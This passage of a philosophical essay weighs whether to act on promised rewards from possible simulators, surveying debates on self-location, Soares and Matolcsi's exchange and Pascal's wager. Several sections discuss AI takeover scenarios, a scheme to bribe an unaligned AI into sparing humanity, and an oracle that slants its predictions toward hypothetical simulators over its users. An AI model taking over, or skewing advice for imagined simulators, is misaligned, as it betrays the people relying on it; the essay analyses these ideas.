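The philosopher Emily Adlam rejects both rules. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when one is. In the first kind, someone who wakes without an alarm doesn't know the time, but a biological process determined when they woke, and their probabilities can reflect what they know about that process. The second kind arises if a scientist makes two identical copies of a person, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking at their hair, each copy can know every physical fact about the experiment and still wonder "which one am I?" No process put "me" into one copy or the other, so a probability would have nothing to reflect. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty and argues that people are not rationally required to divide their confidence in any particular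 way in such cases.

One reply is that people who ignore the proportions will lose bets. In Bostrom's thought experiment about prisoners in a dungeon, 90% of the prisoners win if they all bet according to the proportions. Adlam answers that this shows how to bet if the aim is for as many prisoners as possible to win. A prisoner with a different aim could reasonably bet differently, so the "probability" reflects what the prisoner wants.

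If Adlam is right, we can still use evidence to estimate how likely it is that the world contains many simulations, but not to decide how confident to be that we are in one of them. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), which makes a similar case about quantum mechanics, suggests that there is probably no rationally compelling way to derive probabilities for the simulation hypothesis either. The stone-stacker could then assign zero probability to being in a simulation without making a mistake, and the offer would be worthless.

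I don't think the argument applies to the stone-stacker. Adlam's pure cases require observers with identical experiences, and most simulated people would have lives quite different from the stone-stacker's. If nobody else has exactly the same experiences, the question is whether the one person who has them lives in a simulation. That is a question about what the world is like, and ordinary evidence and priors apply to it.

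*Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses another recent approach, Algorithmic Idealism, which assigns probabilities directly to what a person will experience next, given their present state, instead of counting observers. Its advocate says that people should expect to "wake up" in some kinds of computer simulation but not in others. For someone hoping for a long simulated life, this may be more useful to know than how likely it is that they are in a simulation now.

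### Do the details of our world count against simulation?

Simulation arguments also face a problem because simulated lives would differ from ours. Carlsmith divides these arguments into two types. The first accepts our ordinary picture of the world, adds that our descendants will run many simulations, and asks how we know that we are not in one. Carlsmith imagines waking in a white room with a number on one's hand. According to a sign, nine simulated people and one real person are in such rooms, with numbers drawn at random. If the sign is accurate, the chance of being simulated is about 90%. But if the sign also lists the simulated people as squid-like creatures with tentacles, someone with human arms must be the real person.

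Carlsmith argues that our ordinary picture is closer to the squid case. Historical simulations would get countless details wrong, such as which books stood on a particular shelf. If none of these simulations contains exactly that shelf, a person looking at it can tell that they are not in one.

That seems too easy an escape, and Carlsmith agrees that it fails against the second type of argument. In this type, we start with our observations, including the books, and ask which possible worlds would contain them. Some of these worlds are base realities. Others have a similar structure, but the same books are inside a simulation run by people whose own books were different. If the two sorts of world have similar priors, we should give serious weight to being in a simulation. Carlsmith prefers this version but is wary of it, partly because it is unclear which worlds are similar enough to include,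 and partly because the reasoning comes close to a Pascal's mugging about what to believe.

The researchers Nate Soares and David Matolcsi argued about the same issue with explicit numbers in the comments on Matolcsi's post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi proposes that future humans reward simulated AIs for sparing humanity, so the observer in the dispute is a powerful new AI wondering whether its world is real, but the reasoning applies equally to a person. Soares had earlier written that we are probably in a simulation only to "quite a small degree, compared to raw physics". Matolcsi quotes and disputes this remark in his post.

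Soares puts the probability of being simulated at something like p × 2⁻ᴺ, where p is the probability that the observer lives in base reality and N is the entropy of the distribution from which simulators draw worlds. Entropy measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. Simulators who choose evenly among 1,024 possible worlds have a distribution with ten bits of entropy, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The simulators don't know exactly which worlds physics produces, so they have to draw from a distribution with large entropy, and the chance that a given draw matches the observer's world is about 2⁻ᴺ. If N is 100, that chance is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Simulators could make up for it only by running about 2ᴺ simulations, which nobody would have the resources to do.

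He compared the simulators' task to reconstructing a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. Finding a current arrangement of the particles that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is extremely hard, even though inventing a plausible one is easy.

Matolcsi replied that the observer is just as ignorant as the simulators. An AI that can't work out which worlds physics produces must also spread its expectations about base reality over N bits. Its particular world then has a chance of about 2⁻ᴺ under either hypothesis, and the penalty cancels. In the form of a likelihood ratio:

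odds of simulation = (simulated worlds / real worlds) × P(details if simulated) / P(details if real)

Soares's argument makes the last ratio 2⁻ᴺ, and Matolcsi's makes it one.

Matolcsi gave an example in which intelligent life keeps control of its AI in half of all histories, and each time it succeeds, it runs two simulations of worlds where the AI takes over. For every two histories, there is then one real takeover and two simulated ones. An AI that knows this, but knows about itself only that it is a young AI in a one-planet civilisation, should put the probability that it is simulated at 2/3. If it then learns the strength of the planet's gravity, the number of eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it, the probability stays at 2/3, because each fact is equally surprising in a simulation and in base reality.

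A commenter called dxu defended Soares with Solomonoff induction, the formal version of Occam's razor that worried Yudkowsky. dxu argued that describing a simulated world takes extra bits, because the program has to pick out a history with simulators in it and then find the right simulation, while a program for a real world only has to pick out a history. Matolcsi thought the two descriptions were equally long, since one has to locate the AI on Earth and the other has to locate it on a computer on some other planet. He added that the simulators could even let life evolve on a physical planet and watch from space. Soares answered that this would work if the simulators could run only one simulation, but they could run 2ᴺ, and specifying which one took N more bits.

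By this stage each thought the other was missing the point, and they agreed to bet $100 on the verdict of three judges. The bet never took place, because Matolcsi persuaded Soares that the exponential argument was wrong while they were drafting the terms. The simulators are part of the physical world, so the worlds they create need not be more spread out, in any sense that matters, than the worlds physics creates. They could also wait for real alien life to reach the right stage and use that as their sample. Even if their distribution had very high entropy, an AI that couldn't tell the difference would still have reason to take their offer.

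The commenter dxu still objected that most worlds simulators might invent would look artificial to a perfect reasoner. Such a reasoner would expect to notice if it were in one, so finding nothing artificial would be evidence for base reality. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be hard to fool in this way, but thought this made little difference since simulators could use real aliens.

The exponential penalty applies only if the details of our world are vastly more probable as a product of physics than as a product of simulators' guesses, and if we can tell that they are. Even for an observer who could calculate everything, the penalty would depend on how many more bits it takes to specify our world using the simulators' distribution than using physics. Soares's original formula penalized simulation for the bits needed to specify our world but did not penalize base reality in the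 same way. Matolcsi's argument requires that simulations look, from the inside, like worlds that physics might have produced, and that simulators run enough of them.

Matolcsi has the stronger argument about human beings, because a stone-stacker can't calculate which planets or bookshelves the laws of physics make likely. A smaller penalty on the simulation hypothesis is still possible. If only one simulation in a thousand looked as natural as our world, and base reality always looked natural, the odds in Matolcsi's example would drop from 2 to 1 in favour of simulation to 500 to 1 against.

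### What this does to the break-even promise

If the other three probabilities stay the same, the break-even promise is about 110 million years at Chalmers's 25%, 55 million at Kipping's ceiling of 50%, and just under 28 million at the 99% that Goetz used. Moving from 25% to 99% would greatly change anyone's view of the world, but it reduces the number of promised years needed to justify a day of stacking stones only by a factor of four.

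An exponential penalty, by contrast, would outweigh the request factor, the specificity factor and follow-through combined at 34 bits, about the information in a ten-digit number. Those three factors together come to one in 10 billion. For someone who starts from 25%, a 100-bit penalty would raise the break-even promise from 110 million years to more than 10³⁸ years.

But the penalty has this effect only if the stone-stacker is almost certain of it. Someone who thinks Soares's original argument is 90% likely to be right, and accepts 25% if it's wrong, still has an average probability of about 2.5%. The break-even promise is then about 1.1 billion years.

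## Would simulators ask for odd things, and would they pay?

Even if we were certain that we live in a simulation, we would still have to ask whether the simulators want anything odd from us and whether they would reward us for doing it. In the running example, the request factor is one in a thousand and follow-through is 0.1. Nobody can survey simulators, so any estimate has to start from the reasons someone might have for running a world like ours.

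Whether simulators would keep their promise is a separate problem, because they already have what they wanted by the time the reward is due. An employer who cheats workers soon finds it hard to hire, but people in a simulation can't find out whether those who stacked stones before them got their extra years. Simulators need some other reason to keep the promise, such as kindness or a policy of keeping promises that benefits them elsewhere.

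### What simulators might want

Research is one obvious motive for running simulations. The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), imagines historians who want to know what caused the First World War. They would simulate the period many times with slightly different starting conditions and look for patterns, whereas someone who only wanted to experience the war would need one run or a few. Greene concludes that if we are in a simulation, it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment.

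Historians of this sort have no use for stone stacks, and a message telling people to build them would contaminate the results. The post *Our Reality* imagines an AI with some arbitrary goal that simulates worlds like ours to learn what rival superintelligences might value before it meets them. It too would want to see what happens without interference. A psychologist studying how people respond to strange promises might well make an odd request, but the experiment would be over once the person had decided. Keeping the promise would add nothing to the data, though a code of research ethics might require it.

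Hanson expected most historical simulations to be for entertainment. He describes a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation might last one night and cover one building. If the guest wandered off into the city, the computer might erase the other partygoers and create people in the street instead. A partygoer who wanted to go on living should therefore discourage the guest from leaving and make sure everyone has a good time. Hanson also advises people to stay interesting to the celebrities around them, since a visitor from the future may well have chosen to play one.

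Simulators who want entertainment do reward people in a way, because they keep running the people they enjoy watching. This reward doesn't depend on trusting a promise, but it lasts only as long as the simulators stay interested. Hanson reasons that a simulated world is likely to end sooner than a real one, so its inhabitants should live more for today. That is close to the opposite of giving up a happy day now for hundreds of millions of years later. Hanson also lists strangeness as a dramatic quality, but someone alone in a field piling up stones and taking them down again would be dull to watch.

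*Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a 2018 essay by the cryptographer Wei Dai, lists ways simulated people might get out into a larger world. They might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might also let them out through altruism, as part of an acausal trade (a bargain between parties who can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do), or for reasons of their own, such as wanting someone to talk to or play with.

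Altruistic simulators have little reason to ask for anything before giving a reward, except perhaps a task that benefits the person doing it. One of Goetz's critics also objected that such kind simulators would be unlikely to withhold the reward from everyone else.

Simulators who want company might want a test, because they have to choose whom to invite. They would also have a reason to deliver the reward, since they want the guest to go on living, at least until they tire of the guest. But a conversation would make a better test than stones, and simulators could probably learn all they needed by watching.

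Dai recommends that we first become much better at philosophy and leave the search for simulators to a superintelligence descended from us, rather than guess what any of these simulators would like.

Simulators who want to influence choices outside their simulation have the strongest reason to reward a particular act. A person in base reality may be unable to tell whether they are simulated. If simulators reward every simulated copy of this person for some act, the person in base reality has a reason to do it too, so the simulators can influence a world they can't otherwise reach. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a related case, in which someone predicts the future by Solomonoff induction. They have to consider programs that describe other universes, some of which may contain beings who simulate ours. Such beings could tamper with what happens in their simulation to change what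 we predict, and so try to steer our behaviour.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that such a being would do this only if it expected to gain influence. It would have no reason to simulate people who never act on guesses about simulators. It would also want the requested act to be useful to it when done in base reality, and it is hard to see who would benefit from a day of stacking and unstacking stones.

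### Ten planets for sparing one

Matolcsi, who argued with Soares over whether the details of our world count against our being in a simulation, has worked out a detailed offer of this kind. If humanity survives superintelligent AI and spreads across much of the universe, he wants some of our descendants to simulate many civilisations that are about to build such an AI. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators would watch what it does.

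To earn the reward, the AI has to stop anyone from building dangerous rivals, leave the humans otherwise unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, gets at most a server to run on.

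For an AI that wants only to make paperclips, sparing humanity is an odd act. It costs the AI one planet if its world is real, and earns ten if its world is one of these simulations. Matolcsi gives no exact odds, but thinks simulation is the more likely case. Suppose its probability is 2/3 and all the simulators pay. The expected gain is then:

(2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 1) = 6⅓ planets

The AI would break even at a probability of one in eleven, so this is an ordinary gamble and nothing like a Pascal's mugging.

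Matolcsi offers an AI ten planets for leaving people alone, minus a deduction for anyone it kills while taking over, and ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't object to. An AI that permanently leaves only some humans alive and free would still get two planets. He thinks an AI could work out roughly what such simulators want, because predicting what humans will approve of is much like what it had to do in training.

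The promise of payment is meant to be credible even though each simulated AI has already spared its humans by the time payment is due. The descendants would pay in order to protect people in other worlds, where humanity has lost control and a real AI is deciding what to do with them. That AI has a reason to spare them only if it expects simulators to pay. If it is good at predicting people, it will expect this only if people in the successful worlds do pay.

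Matolcsi thinks some simulators would. Before they knew how things would turn out, they were afraid for their friends and children, and they would have to give up only a tiny part of what they would own, which a few willing people could provide. He also offers the post itself as evidence, since an AI that reads it will learn that at least one person intends to pay, and can infer that people in similar civilisations have had the same idea.

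### Can anyone make this promise?

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, advised against committing to the scheme because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Shlegeris would commit only to thinking carefully about the argument once superintelligence exists, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seemed good.

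Dai doubted that a commitment was possible, because nothing we do today can bind the people who would have to keep it. On either view the offer is weaker, because the AI would be relying on people who have not yet decided whether to do so.

Matolcsi worried that careful thinking would lead him to break the commitment. A million years after everything had turned out well, he would no longer be afraid, and might decide that ten planets was too much to give for one. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self to hand over the planets anyway. Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and expected the adult to ignore the vow. Matolcsi replied that an adult would probably keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune that way.

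Dai doubted this too. A rich adult would hardly miss the money, because each extra dollar matters less the more a person has. But future utilitarians who turned every planet into something they valued would lose the full value of each planet they gave up.

Matolcsi also suggested a weaker commitment to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks appear and the known drawbacks and benefits still look about the same as in 2024. This addresses much of Shlegeris's concern but not Dai's.

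Dai seems right that the promise binds nobody, but the AI doesn't need a binding one. One commenter suggested that an AI with no idea whether people would keep the promise would put the chance at one half and still accept. With the same figures as before, the expected gain would fall from 6⅓ planets to 3. It would stay above zero as long as that chance was more than 5%, so even the stone-stacker's follow-through of 0.1 would be enough.

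Soares questioned whether the descendants would have enough resources to keep their promise. He was thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which history keeps splitting into branches. Survivors in the successful branches would have to give up resources on behalf of people in the failed ones. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, there is one successful branch for about every 2⁷⁵ (38 billion trillion) failures. Even by giving up everything they owned, the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for the people in the failed branches.

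Matolcsi answered that the payers could come from branches that split from ours much earlier, perhaps 200 years ago. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events starting 50 years ago would very likely have been enough to save us, because different people would have been born. But he expected survivors in such distant branches to have so many lost populations to rescue that they would have little to spare for ours.

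Yudkowsky and Soares make a more basic objection in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on superintelligence. They see no particular reason for an AI to think that simulators would favour kindness to humans. Some alien might be upset if the AI spared humans. They add that the AI starts out on the humans' planet, where the resources would be especially useful to it early on.

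Matolcsi had addressed both points a year earlier. If an AI asks who would simulate Earth just before a takeover, the descendants of a civilisation like ours are an obvious candidate. Some of these descendants might be AIs that wiped out their makers, but he thinks surviving humans would have at least as good a reason to run the simulations.

As for the early resources, Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of range. Allowing for aliens who might be expanding towards us, he puts the loss at one part in 100 million per year at most, and says the simulators could raise their offer to cover it. His case is fairly strong as long as rival simulators with opposite aims don't offer more, because the AI's situation suggests who the simulators are and what they want.

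### From planets to stones

A person considering the stone stacks has much less to go on than the AI. Matolcsi writes that people have no clear best guess about what simulators expect of them. If we live in the kind of simulation he proposes, the simulators are testing the AI and may want nothing from us. He would also give any conscious humans in it an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed, whatever they had done. His only guess is that simulators want people to follow ordinary morality. He still sometimes tries to pray, because it would be embarrassing if simulators answered people who asked and he had never tried.

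Simulations for trade or science may be fairly common. A commenter on *Are we so good to simulate* guessed, with very little confidence, that they make up more than one part in 100,000 of all "measure", the weight each world gets in a count of everything that exists. The commenter thought perhaps half of them would be set at roughly our point in history, when powerful AI seems close. The share of people like us who live in such simulations could then be much larger, because most of reality contains nobody like us. But the simulators would probably be interested in whoever was about to gain power, and someone who stacks stones has little to trade with them.

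Some invented figures show how the motives combine. Let 99% of simulators be researchers, entertainers and others who have little use for requests. One in 2,000 of them offers a reward for an odd act, and those who do keep the promise 1% of the time. The remaining 1% want influence outside the simulation. One in 20 of these makes such an offer, and pays 20% of the time. Then:

request factor = (0.99 × 0.0005) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.001

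follow-through = [(0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2)] / 0.001 ≈ 0.1

Both results match the running example. The simulators who want influence make about half of the offers but deliver about 95% of the rewards, and they have the greatest need for the act to be useful in base reality. On these figures, a specificity factor of one in a million is probably too high for stacking stones, since nearly all the simulators who deliver rewards would want something else.

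### Simulators who stop the program

Acting on a guess about simulators could also make things worse. Greene argues that people in a research simulation might cause the simulators to end it, and worries about two ways this could happen.

One is to build ancestor simulations of our own. These would have to run on the simulators' computer, and if they contained further simulations, the demand for computing power could grow without limit. Programmers today usually stop a runaway program. Simulators could instead make simulated people lose interest in building computers that can run such simulations, but the simulation would then no longer show how real people behave.

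Greene's example is Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her own past. Her program stops any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program too. If Margaret decides to run it, she is almost certainly in one of the simulations and about to be shut down. Greene thinks she should not run it. If she expects any real Margaret to make the same choice, she can also conclude that she is not simulated.

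The descendants in Matolcsi's proposal would face a similar choice, which is a reason to doubt they would run his simulations. His fallback, using physical planets, would avoid the runaway computation.

The other danger is finding out that we are simulated. Greene discusses a 2014 proposal by the physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage to look for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays, and compares such tests to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. We would learn little from finding nothing, because a good simulation might show no signs. A positive result could change history and ruin, say, a study of how world wars affect political systems, so the simulators might stop the program.

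Instead of ending the simulation, the simulators might reward us for discovering it or move everyone to paradise, but Greene calls the idea of paradise "similar to speculative theology". Programmers routinely stop programs that misbehave, which is at least some evidence for termination, but we have no comparable evidence for paradise. The discovery might change less than Greene fears, however, because billions of people already believe that someone created the world, and they still hold elections and fight wars.

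Stacking stones because of an argument is safer than running a cosmic-ray test. Greene points out that people in base reality would also theorise about simulations, so theorising does not make a simulation less accurate. Hanson even suggests that simulators might be unhappy if too few people talked about being simulated. Someone in base reality could also be persuaded by the argument to stack stones. But they could not receive a real message from simulators, or a reward that other people could see, which gives researchers running a simulation a further reason not to send either.

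Even a tiny risk of termination matters to someone who cares about other people, because everyone shares the risk. Suppose stacking stones has a one in 100 billion chance of earning the reward and the same chance of ending the simulation, and 8 billion people have an average of 15,000 happy days left. The stone-stacker's own expected loss from termination is about a hundredth of a second, but the expected loss for everyone together is 1,200 days. A stone-stacker who valued other people's days as much as their own would need a promise of about 330 billion years to break even, instead of 270 million.

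## Why would this act be rewarded, and not its opposite?

The specificity factor, the one-in-a-million chance that stacking stones is the act simulators reward, lowers the probability of the reward more than any other figure. Counting possible acts gives a rough idea of how it could be so small. The break-even promise calculated so far assumes that someone who refuses the offer has no chance of a reward, and counting also shows why that assumption is a problem.

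### How many odd acts are there?

Suppose odd acts differ only in their answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stones are large, whether the work starts before noon and whether the stacks come down at the end. One question distinguishes two acts, two distinguish four, and N distinguish 2ᴺ. If simulators reward exactly one of these acts, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each has a 2⁻ᴺ chance of being rewarded. Each question adds one bit, so the running example's one in a million corresponds to about twenty questions, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

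Each further question halves the probability and so doubles the number of promised years needed to break even. Ten more questions would raise that number about a thousandfold, from some 290 million to nearly 300 billion.

Twenty bits is not much. Ten words picked freely from a list of 1,000 take about 100 bits, although most such strings would be gibberish. But simulators may not care about every detail. If they would accept stones of any size, at any hour, those questions no longer matter and the share rises. The acts also need not be equally likely. Simulators who send no message but want somebody to do the act would have to pick one that people might guess. That favours simple acts over complicated ones, but it hardly favours acts involving stones over other simple acts.

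### The chance that refusing pays

If an ordinary happy day were also on the list of equally likely acts, it would have the same one-in-a-million share as stacking stones, so stacking would have no advantage. The chain of four probabilities gives stacking an advantage only because it leaves out simulators who reward anything ordinary, and those simulators still matter to someone deciding how to spend the day.

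Let pₐ be the probability that stacking stones earns the promised life, and pᵣ the probability that refusing earns it. Refusing here means considering the offer and then spending the day as one would have anyway. With N days promised and c days given up:

expected gain = (pₐ − pᵣ) × N − c

break-even promise = c / (pₐ − pᵣ)

The earlier figure of 270 million years comes from setting pₐ to 10⁻¹¹ and pᵣ to zero. If refusing is half as likely to earn the reward as stacking, the break-even promise doubles to about 550 million years. If pᵣ is only one part in a thousand below pₐ, the difference is 10⁻¹⁴, and the break-even promise is 10¹⁴ days, or about 270 billion years. If the two are equal, the promised days cancel, the stone-stacker expects to lose one happy day, and no finite promise helps. If pᵣ is larger, a longer promise makes stacking worse. With pᵣ one part in a thousand above pₐ, a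 promise of 10¹⁴ days raises the expected loss from one day to two.

The formula assumes that both rewards last equally long. If they don't, we multiply each reward's probability by its length, so a reward for refusing that is half as likely but twice as long still cancels the reward for stacking stones. The chance that simulators punish stone-stacking with long misery is also a reason to refuse.

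### Rival gods

Critics of Pascal's wager have long made a similar correction. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher J. L. Mackie later added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin as further candidates. James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to invent more. For every real number x, there could be a god who likes contemplating x better than anything else.

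*The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, by the philosopher Craig Duncan (2018), explains that rivals of this kind don't help an unbeliever much. If one god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, either faith offers some chance of salvation, while unbelief offers none. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2007 post compared this to a game in which choosing 1 wins a lottery ticket and choosing 0 wins nothing. People at other tables may be winning tickets in other games, but that is no reason to choose 0. Similarly, the possibility of simulators who reward hopping or humming makes a reward for stacking stones less likely without making refusal any better.

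The objection makes unbelief as good a bet as belief only if there might be a god who prefers unbelievers. Duncan considers a "skeptic-favoring god" who saves unbelievers and annihilates everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a similar figure, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. If salvation has infinite value, any nonzero chance of such a god gives unbelief infinite expected value too.

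Duncan thinks this victory is too easy, because it depends on the ties that infinite rewards create. To make the probabilities matter again, he replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number H. Belief is then the better bet only if:

p(god who favours Christians) − p(god who favours sceptics) > f / H

Here f is finite and covers the worldly costs and benefits. This is the stone-stacker's formula again, with H as the promised days and f as the day given up. As H grows, f / H shrinks towards zero, and the choice then depends only on whether the first god is more probable than the second.

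Defenders of Pascal's wager have argued that a traditional God is more probable than the alternatives. The encyclopedia reports Jeff Jordan's suggestion that outlandish gods have "no backing of tradition", and an argument by William Lycan and George Schlesinger that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis. Duncan grants that the New Testament purports to provide evidence for a god who favours Christians, and that no scripture supports a god who favours sceptics. But he argues that a responsible person should not judge the first god more probable than the second, because the Gospels contain inconsistencies and people who were not eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events.

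That is a demanding standard, because even poor testimony may be slightly better than none, and a slight advantage is enough when H is arbitrarily large. The stone-stacker lacks even poor testimony. Without a message, neither tradition nor scripture favours stacking stones, and "reward those who stack" is about as simple as "reward those who don't".

### Do the chances cancel exactly?

In the exchange about typing QWERTYUIOP, a second commenter agreed that, without evidence, saving lives and ending them had exactly the same prior probability as far as anyone knew. The reply was that these are different scenarios, and that an AI might calculate their probabilities without trying to make them match. Yudkowsky said that with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a difference in probability of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) would outweigh all the AI's other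 goals. When a commenter objected that he was assuming the difference favoured paying, he answered that a negative difference would cause the same problem, because a trivial imbalance between remote possibilities would still decide what the AI did.

Hiller and Hasan (2023) nevertheless defend cancellation in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They continue Bostrom's dialogue. After Pascal has tried several ways of assigning probabilities to the mugger's promises, a Mysterious Stranger asks what would happen if Pascal declined and someone else in the alley then gave him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining. The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal replies that it seems no less likely than the mugger keeping his word.

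Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once someone has included it in the calculation. The mugger makes remote rewards for paying salient but leaves out equally remote rewards for refusing. They allow Pascal to discount the mugger's reward if he realises that a symmetrical possibility, which he had previously left out, cancels its expected value. If the mugger raises a series of possibilities, Pascal needs another series that matches it one to one, with the same probability and reward in each pair.

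On this view, a probability should not be ignored just because it is small. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal counts the slight chance that the emissions from a car journey will do harm, because the chance that they will do good is smaller. He also counts the risk that the mugger will knock him out. The mugger suggests dividing this risk into the chances of a blow at each quadrillionth of a second, each of which is negligible. But stepping back lowers every one of those chances, so no opposite chance cancels them. By contrast, the chance that Pascal's wallet will grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if he hands it over does cancel, because for all anyone can tell the wallet is just as likely to fly into Pascal's own sink if he keeps it.

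For every simulator who rewards stone-stacking with N days, we can imagine one who rewards refusal with N days, but that doesn't show that the two are equally probable. Even equal probabilities may not settle whether to stack if there are infinitely many possible rewards. Suppose that each side has an endless list of possible rewards, each with an expected value of one day. If we pair the first reward for stacking with the first for refusing, the second with the second, and so on, nothing is left over. If we instead pair the second reward for stacking with the first for refusing, the third with the second, and so on, the first reward for stacking is left over, which favours stacking by one day. Both matchings are one to one on the rewards they use, and nothing in the lists makes either one correct.

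A single finite promise avoids that difficulty, and it doesn't require exact symmetry between the two probabilities, as a promise with no upper limit would. For a promise of 10¹⁴ days, refusing is better as long as the probabilities match to within one part in a thousand. For 10¹⁷ days, or about 270 trillion years, they have to match to within one part in a million.

It is reasonable to treat two options as exactly symmetric when swapping them would change nothing that matters, as with choosing which of two identical stones to pick up first. Stacking and refusing differ in ways that could matter to a simulator. Hardly anyone spends a day stacking stones, so a simulator who rewarded everyone who didn't would have to reward billions of people. Simulators with limited resources might prefer to reward the few who stack. But some simulators may want to find out who can resist a bad argument, and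 they would need to reward only people who had considered the offer and refused. Yudkowsky's post has a god of this sort, a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into Heaven. These considerations are very unlikely to balance exactly.

Uncertainty about which act has the advantage can still produce a balance. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that stacking has an advantage of 10⁻¹¹, a 10% chance that refusing has the same advantage, and an 80% chance that neither has any. The average difference is zero. If the chance for refusing were 9%, the average would favour stacking by 10⁻¹³, and the break-even promise would be about 27 billion years. If it were 11%, no promise would be long enough, and nobody can defend choosing 9% over 11% in a matter like this.

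Hiller and Hasan's Stranger accepts that some of the remote possibilities may be more likely "in some objective sense", and even that Pascal should perhaps take the offer if the totals differ. The Stranger relies on the claim that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to think one total is higher than the other. That is a good reason for the stone-stacker to reject an argument that counts only rewards for stacking, but it does not show that the true difference is zero. Someone who found even a weak reason to expect a reward for one act rather than its opposite would no longer be in Pascal's position.

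### An oracle that guesses what simulators want

Matolcsi's post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes how such a reason might arise. In its example, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe if they make a given decision. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in.

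By any normal calculation the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the oracle reasons that a short simulation containing only itself and its observations would take little computing power, so there could be millions of simulated decisions for each real one of this importance. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators want to influence oracles in base reality. It then works out that, among civilisations that might run such simulations, the aliens' values are more common than the humans'. Simulators are therefore more likely to show a pleased president if the oracle recommends giving in, so the oracle predicts that this recommendation will please the president.

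Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that estimates the distribution of simulators' values as well as it can and then serves those values. If that is right, we can know something about what simulators would reward without knowing who they are.

A commenter objected that simulators are no more likely to be on one side than the other. The oracle might, for instance, be in a simulation run by humans who had won the war and wanted to counteract the aliens' influence. Matolcsi replied that "total agnosticism" was not enough, since simulators would clearly prefer people to hand over power in this way than not to. Another critic doubted that even unlimited computing power would reveal what simulators value. Almost any goal gives a civilisation a reason to want more influence, so running simulations to gain influence is about equally good evidence for every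 goal. Matolcsi conceded that the inference was speculative, but expected a superintelligence to learn something about the distribution of simulators' values, and thought anything above zero would be enough.

The shared interest is probably less universal than Matolcsi suggests. Historians who want to watch an undisturbed past would not want its inhabitants to start serving simulators. The shared interest also gives simulators little reason to reward stacking stones in particular. They might be pleased to find someone willing to act on a guess about their wishes, but they would get more from a person who waited for a better guess. Suppose this willingness still makes them slightly more likely to reward stacking, so that out of every 1,000 simulators who would reward either stacking or refusing, 501 reward stacking and 499 reward refusing. If the two probabilities add up to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, they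 differ by 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the break-even promise is about 68 billion years.

Matolcsi would not object to the form of the stone-stacker's offer. He blames the oracle's mistake partly on people who ask it only for probabilities, when they should also consider how much each outcome matters. A pleased president in a brief simulation matters very little, but a real reward in the simulators' world does matter, and Matolcsi regards a promise of one as a fair deal that should influence a decision. Still, he recommends that nobody change their behaviour because of arguments like his. He asks anyone about to do something unusual on such grounds to write to him first, so he can try to talk them out of it.

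### Who would pay more?

In Matolcsi's earlier proposal, where surviving humans reward simulated AIs for sparing humanity, the simulators' wishes are easier to guess. Matolcsi accepted that an AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it became radically uncertain and ignored them all, but he thought this unlikely. The commenter Lucius Bushnaq pointed to a rival simulator with an obvious motive, an AI that had already taken over. It could let the young AIs in its simulations pursue their own goals without interference.

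The rival AI has an advantage if humans had little chance of winning. Suppose that chance was one in a thousand, and that humans would run a million simulations if they won. The expected number of human-run simulations is then 1,000. If the rival wins the other 999 times and runs 100,000 simulations each time, its expected number is 99,900. A young AI that knew it was in one of these simulations should put the chance that humans are running it at about 1%. The rival achieves this with a tenth as many simulations as the humans would run, and its simulations can be short and crude as long as they fool a young AI.

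Matolcsi answered that the rival would need more resources to reward the simulated AIs than to run the simulations, because it would have to offer them more than humanity does. With the figures above, a 1% chance of the ten planets that humans offer is worth a tenth of a planet. To match that, the rival would have to give each of its 100,000 simulated AIs about a tenth of a planet, or some 10,000 planets in all. In return it would get the use of one planet, Earth, in the world where it took over. An AI that values every planet equally would not make that trade, though some humans would give up many planets to save Earth because the people they love live on it.

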